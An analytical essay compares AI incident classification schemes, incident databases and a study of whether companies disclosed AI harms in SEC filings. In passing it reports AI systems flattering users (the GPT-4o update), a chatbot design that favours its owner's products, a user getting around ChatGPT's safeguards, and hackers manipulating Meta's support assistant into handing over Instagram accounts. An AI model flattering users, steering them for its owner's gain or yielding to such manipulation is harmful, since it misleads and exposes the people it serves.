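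*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) turns these definitions into instructions for classifying incidents. If someone used a system for its evident purpose, the incident counts as intended use, even if errors, bias or the design caused the harm. If someone used it for something else, the incident counts as misuse, even if the software worked perfectly. The classifier also records whether the misuser was a deployer, a user or an outsider, but leaves foreseeability for lawyers to judge. The study reports its results under other labels and gives no overall split between intended use and misuse.

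The distinction between intended use and misuse is hard to apply to a general-purpose system, because the provider offers it for nearly any purpose and then excludes particular uses in its terms. A provider can therefore classify a harmful use as misuse by forbidding it. OpenAI relied on its terms in this way when it argued that Adam Raine had broken them by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. The category of foreseeable misuse exists partly to stop providers from escaping responsibility this way.

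The scheme also fails to separate self-interested design from honest error, because a provider that builds a product to serve itself at users' expense is acting within the product's purpose.

### Misusers' goals and the three groups of risk

Google DeepMind researchers Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) focused more on motive. In *Generative AI Misuse*, they examined about 200 media reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024 and classified the goals of the people responsible, which included influencing public opinion, making money, defrauding people and harassing them. Their classification distinguishes someone who fills a website with AI text to earn advertising income from someone who wants to humiliate a former partner, whereas MIT's scheme would call both intentional. It covers only misuse, so it doesn't classify a provider's own motives, and a goal inferred from a news story may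 be wrong.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review that many governments support, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into the broader groups of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, influence campaigns, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable answers and loss of human control. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and on people's autonomy, arise from widespread use.

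These groups suit a review of the science because each calls for different expertise. Self-interested design fits none of them well. A chatbot that quietly recommends its owner's most profitable product has not malfunctioned, and its owner is not malicious in the usual sense. If thousands of companies did the same, the practice could perhaps become a systemic risk.

### Six cases under three schemes

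The table applies three of the schemes to cases that differ in motive. Some of the classifications are debatable.

| Case | TASRA type | MIT intent | EU purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic tool in Kenya, unsafe advice | Too small for the tree, otherwise Type 3 | Unintentional | Within purpose |
| SABRE, biased lists of flights | Type 4 | Intentional | Within purpose |
| GPT-4o update, flattery | Type 3 | Unintentional | Within purpose |
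| Grok, sexualised pictures of real people | Type 4, at least from 5 January | Intentional | Misuse by users, if X's rules define the purpose |
| Extortionists who used Claude | Type 4 for Anthropic, Type 5 for the extortionists | Intentional | Misuse by users |
| Claude in military planning | Type 6, if the military counts as a creator | Intentional for enemy fighters, unintentional for mistaken targets | Within purpose, except for the uses Anthropic prohibited |

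The EU column's classification of the military case is hypothetical, because the AI Act does not cover systems exclusively for military use.

SABRE is grouped with different cases in each column. MIT's scheme groups it with the extortionists, because its owners expected the harm. The EU's groups it with the clinic tool, because travel agents used it as its owners intended. The TASRA tree groups it with Grok, as the product of a company that accepted harm for revenue. This last grouping is uncertain. The owners gained bookings by taking them from rival airlines, so one could say that they intended the rivals' loss. That would make SABRE a Type 5 case, although the Type 5 label, "criminal weaponization", does not fit a biased flight list well.

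An analyst can't use the MIT field to separate greed from malice. Under that scheme, four of the six cases are wholly or partly intentional, including cases involving an airline, an army and a gang.

The extortion case's label depends on whose intent the classifier considers. Anthropic expected its models to have a major impact, knew that criminals could misuse them and did not want anyone harmed. Those answers lead to Type 4, "willful indifference". X gets the same label for leaving Grok's image editor available to subscribers after Ofcom had contacted it. The shared label seems unfair because Anthropic looks for criminals and bans them, but the tree has no question about precautions. If the classifier considers the extortionists' intent instead, the case is Type 5 and the record omits Anthropic.

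A better record would have a separate entry for each actor, giving their role, motive and attitude to the harm. For Grok, the entry for a user might read "amusement, harm foreseen", and the entry for X "revenue, harm foreseen from 5 January, earlier unknown". Under the instructions that Allmendinger and colleagues wrote, a record identifies the provider, the deployer, the supplier of any component involved and whoever misused the system, but not their motives. Many entries for motive would have to be "unknown", which would at least show readers how little evidence there is.

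### What counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive that opened in November 2020, held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, according to Hoffmann. Slattery and colleagues mention over 3,000 "real-world instances" in the same database. They were probably counting news reports, several of which can describe one incident.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires an incident to involve a specific event, actual harm or a near miss, and an AI system without which the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way. It is a near miss if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and switches itself off, because the safeguard worked. Editors include accidental, negligent and malicious harm. They record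 public allegations without ruling on whether each one is true.

Incidents have no standard size. A whole propaganda campaign can count as one incident, and a notable event within it can count as another. A single record could cover the estimated three million sexualised pictures generated by Grok, or just one forged video of a politician. A count of incidents is therefore a poor measure of how many people AI has harmed.

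The OECD runs a monitor that automatically groups news reports and includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. One entry, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Raises Security Concerns for US Financial Database* (2026), concerns a letter in which a trade group warned that criminals might use Mythos to break into a database of investors' trades, though nobody had done so. Researchers who want to count actual harm have to remove such entries first.

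### The MIT tracker's figures

MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies the causal and domain taxonomies to the whole AI Incident Database. It classifies about half of the reported incidents as intentional, and malicious actors are the largest domain. An earlier version, MIT's *Risk Classification Overview*, puts the intentional share at 51% and the malicious share at 35%. Of the 426 incidents in the malicious domain, 329 involved fraud, scams or the manipulation of particular people. Among incidents from 2025, the malicious share was 57%.

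Because 51% of incidents were intentional and 35% were in the malicious domain, at least about 16% of all incidents were intentional but belonged to another domain, such as discrimination or privacy. Most cases of self-interested design would be among these, mixed with other kinds of incident, but the two figures don't show how many there are.

A language model classifies the incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original method, in which a Claude model reads all the reports of an incident, summarises them, identifies the harms and assigns the categories. In a separate step, the model rates the severity of each harm using only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the news stories had led it to misclassify some harms. It also writes a short justification for every decision, which lets people trace its mistakes.

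In 2025 Mylius estimated from spot checks that the system's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. The company Arcola AI now runs the system, and MIT reports that it agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. How encouraging this is depends on how often the experts agree. The physicians in the Kenyan study often disagreed, and intent is probably harder to judge from a news story than treatment is from a patient's notes. MIT advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

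### Reporting bias and rising counts

An incident enters the database only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and publishes a report, and someone submits that report. Hoffmann points out that the database therefore reflects journalists' habits. It contains too many events that attract attention or fit current debates, and probably too few in which an ordinary system caused harm because of where someone used it.

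This selection affects motives unequally, because self-interested design is particularly easy to miss. Passengers booked through SABRE seldom noticed their losses, and customers whose chatbot favours a sponsor may not notice theirs either. Malicious use can also stay hidden, especially espionage, but a victim of fraud eventually notices the missing money and may go to the police.

Some harms never form an incident. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* notes that its severity scale can't capture harms that accumulate over many events, such as the loss of jobs. Hoffmann adds students' overreliance on AI and the effects of AI companions on relationships. Incident databases also leave out benefits by design, such as any errors prevented at the Kenyan clinics, so they can't show whether helpful uses outnumber harmful ones.

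MIT's *Timeline* reports that since 2021 the intentional share of incidents has risen every year, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year. The intentional share can rise without any increase in malicious use if the database receives fewer reports of other incidents. In an invented example, a database receives 100 malicious incidents and 200 system failures in one year, and 100 malicious incidents and 75 failures in the next. The malicious share rises from 33% to 57%. Reports of failures might fall because journalists lose interest in routine ones or because systems become more reliable.

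The number of incidents can't show a rate either, because a rate needs a denominator. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reported frauds grow from 100 to 300 while the number of AI users grows from 100 million to 1 billion. Reported frauds per million users fall from 1 to 0.3. Total harm has still risen, but the average user has become less likely to commit fraud. The number of users may not be the right denominator, since one gang can defraud thousands of people.

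News coverage can make a real increase look smaller. A newspaper that covered the first voice-cloning scam in its city may ignore the fiftieth. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a sample that does not depend on the news, such as a yearly survey asking the same questions about fraud.

### AI incidents and American securities filings

In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues used the incident databases to study whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose their material risks, meaning risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. These disclosures are public, and a company may be liable for misleading statements in them. The share of large American companies in the S&P 500 index that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in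 2023 to 72% in 2025.

The researchers combined three databases, removed duplicates and reports without actual harm, and kept 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. More than two-thirds came from the OECD's monitor. They also collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed a system involved in at least one incident. Two Claude models assigned each incident, and each passage about AI harm in the filings, to one of MIT's 24 subdomains. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's agreement with a human was 0.92, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

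They then compared each incident with the company's filings in force when the incident began and with its next regular filing. This was possible only for companies that had filed with the SEC both before and after the incident, which left 1,901 incidents.

| Risk type disclosed before the incident? | Disclosed afterwards? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
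| Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

Two November 2024 incidents involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, show how the matching works. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned investors that its AI could produce "harmful content", so the incident counts as disclosed. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not mention that kind of harm in any filing before or after the incident.

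Companies did not disclose the type of risk involved in half of the incidents, and the disclosure rate varied widely by type. Filings covered the risk in 67% of system failures, which include malfunctions, false answers and attacks on AI systems. They covered it in only 2% (4 of 169) of what the study calls social system harms, which include damage to the information people share, disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power.

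Companies disclose more overall than they used to, with the undisclosed share falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social harms, the share barely changed, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

Companies' own incidents had little effect on what they disclosed. The researchers found 972 cases in which a company began to disclose a type of risk, and only 6% of them came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Most of the increase in disclosure came after the release of ChatGPT, when many companies adopted similar warnings at about the same time. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, and only 23 incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved.

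In April 2026, for instance, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to give them control of Instagram accounts. In its next filing, Meta wrote more about the security risks of AI agents but did not acknowledge that this attack had happened.

### How firm the result is

If a company discloses many risks, many of its later incidents will match one of them by chance. To test for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. By chance alone, companies would have already disclosed the risk type of 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms. The actual figures were 62% and 1%, so chance does not explain the gap between the two categories. The gap also appears within single companies, such as Alphabet, which had already disclosed the risk type of 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms.

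The size of the gap depends heavily on how finely one divides the risks. The researchers repeated the comparison with MIT's seven domains, and then counted an incident as disclosed if the company had mentioned any AI harm at all.

| What counts as a match | All incidents undisclosed | System failures undisclosed | Social harms undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
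| Same domain (7) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

The researchers prefer the 24 types because a warning about inaccurate chatbots shouldn't count as a warning about damage to public debate. That is a sensible choice, but the share of social harms that companies leave out falls from 98% to 58% with a looser match. Companies leave out a smaller share of system failures at every level of matching.

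Matching by type also favors companies because it counts general statements as disclosure. The researchers checked a sample of 94 matches and found that the filing described the harm in 89, but almost half of those descriptions were general sentences about the company's AI as a whole. Tesla's warnings described crashes with its driver-assistance system switched on, while Alphabet's often listed possible problems. A stricter test would find that fewer than half of the incidents were disclosed.

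The sample leaves out much of the AI industry. OpenAI is excluded because it does not file with the SEC, though it appears in more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The sample also underrepresents malicious use, which accounts for 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 in the sample, largely because the records often name no company that provided or deployed the system. The study is therefore much better evidence about large companies' own products than about what criminals do with AI. It also shares the databases' bias towards big, English-speaking companies and well-publicised harms.

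### Self-interest in disclosure

Companies tended to describe AI risk as a risk to themselves. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in MIT's domain of AI failures and limitations, the relevant passages mentioned harm only to the company, through fines, lawsuits, lost revenue or a damaged reputation.

The law largely explains this, because the filings exist to protect investors, and a harm that costs the company nothing has no obvious place in them. Leaving it out isn't illegal in itself and doesn't prove that anyone wanted to hide it. Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed harm cost the company little or the company kept quiet about an expensive one.

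They favour the explanation that companies disclose a harm when somebody can hold them legally responsible for it. A person whose data a company has leaked can sue or complain to a regulator, but when a search engine weakens a country's independent press, most of the people harmed have no legal claim. The fraud figures support this explanation. Although scams ought to worry any platform, 42% of fraud incidents went undisclosed, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. The size of an incident may also matter. Amazon had disclosed the risk type beforehand in only 8 of 150 incidents, perhaps because none of them was large enough to concern its investors.

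*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) cites studies that found companies also often played down climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators pressed them to disclose more. However, more disclosure is not always more informative. Allmendinger and colleagues note that companies' cybersecurity warnings predicted later breaches less well after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include them regardless of their actual exposure.

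The researchers suggest two remedies. Rules could require companies to report harm to other people even when it costs the company nothing. European sustainability rules already apply this principle, known as double materiality, to subjects such as climate and workers. Alternatively, public authorities could fine companies for such harms, which would give investors a reason to care about the harms. Fines would work through companies' self-interest, without anyone having to prove a motive. But an authority has to know about a harm before it can fine anyone, and the harms that companies disclose least are also hard to trace to one product or one victim.

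The filings can also be evidence of intent. A risk factor is a dated public statement that a company knew of a certain kind of harm. After 845 of the incidents, the company could hardly have claimed that it had never thought of such harm. How much this proves depends on the wording. Tesla's warning that its vehicles would be involved in fatal accidents shows foresight, while a list that includes "harmful content" among a dozen other problems mainly reflects thorough legal drafting. The absence of a warning proves even less, because a company may have foreseen a harm and judged that its investors would not care.
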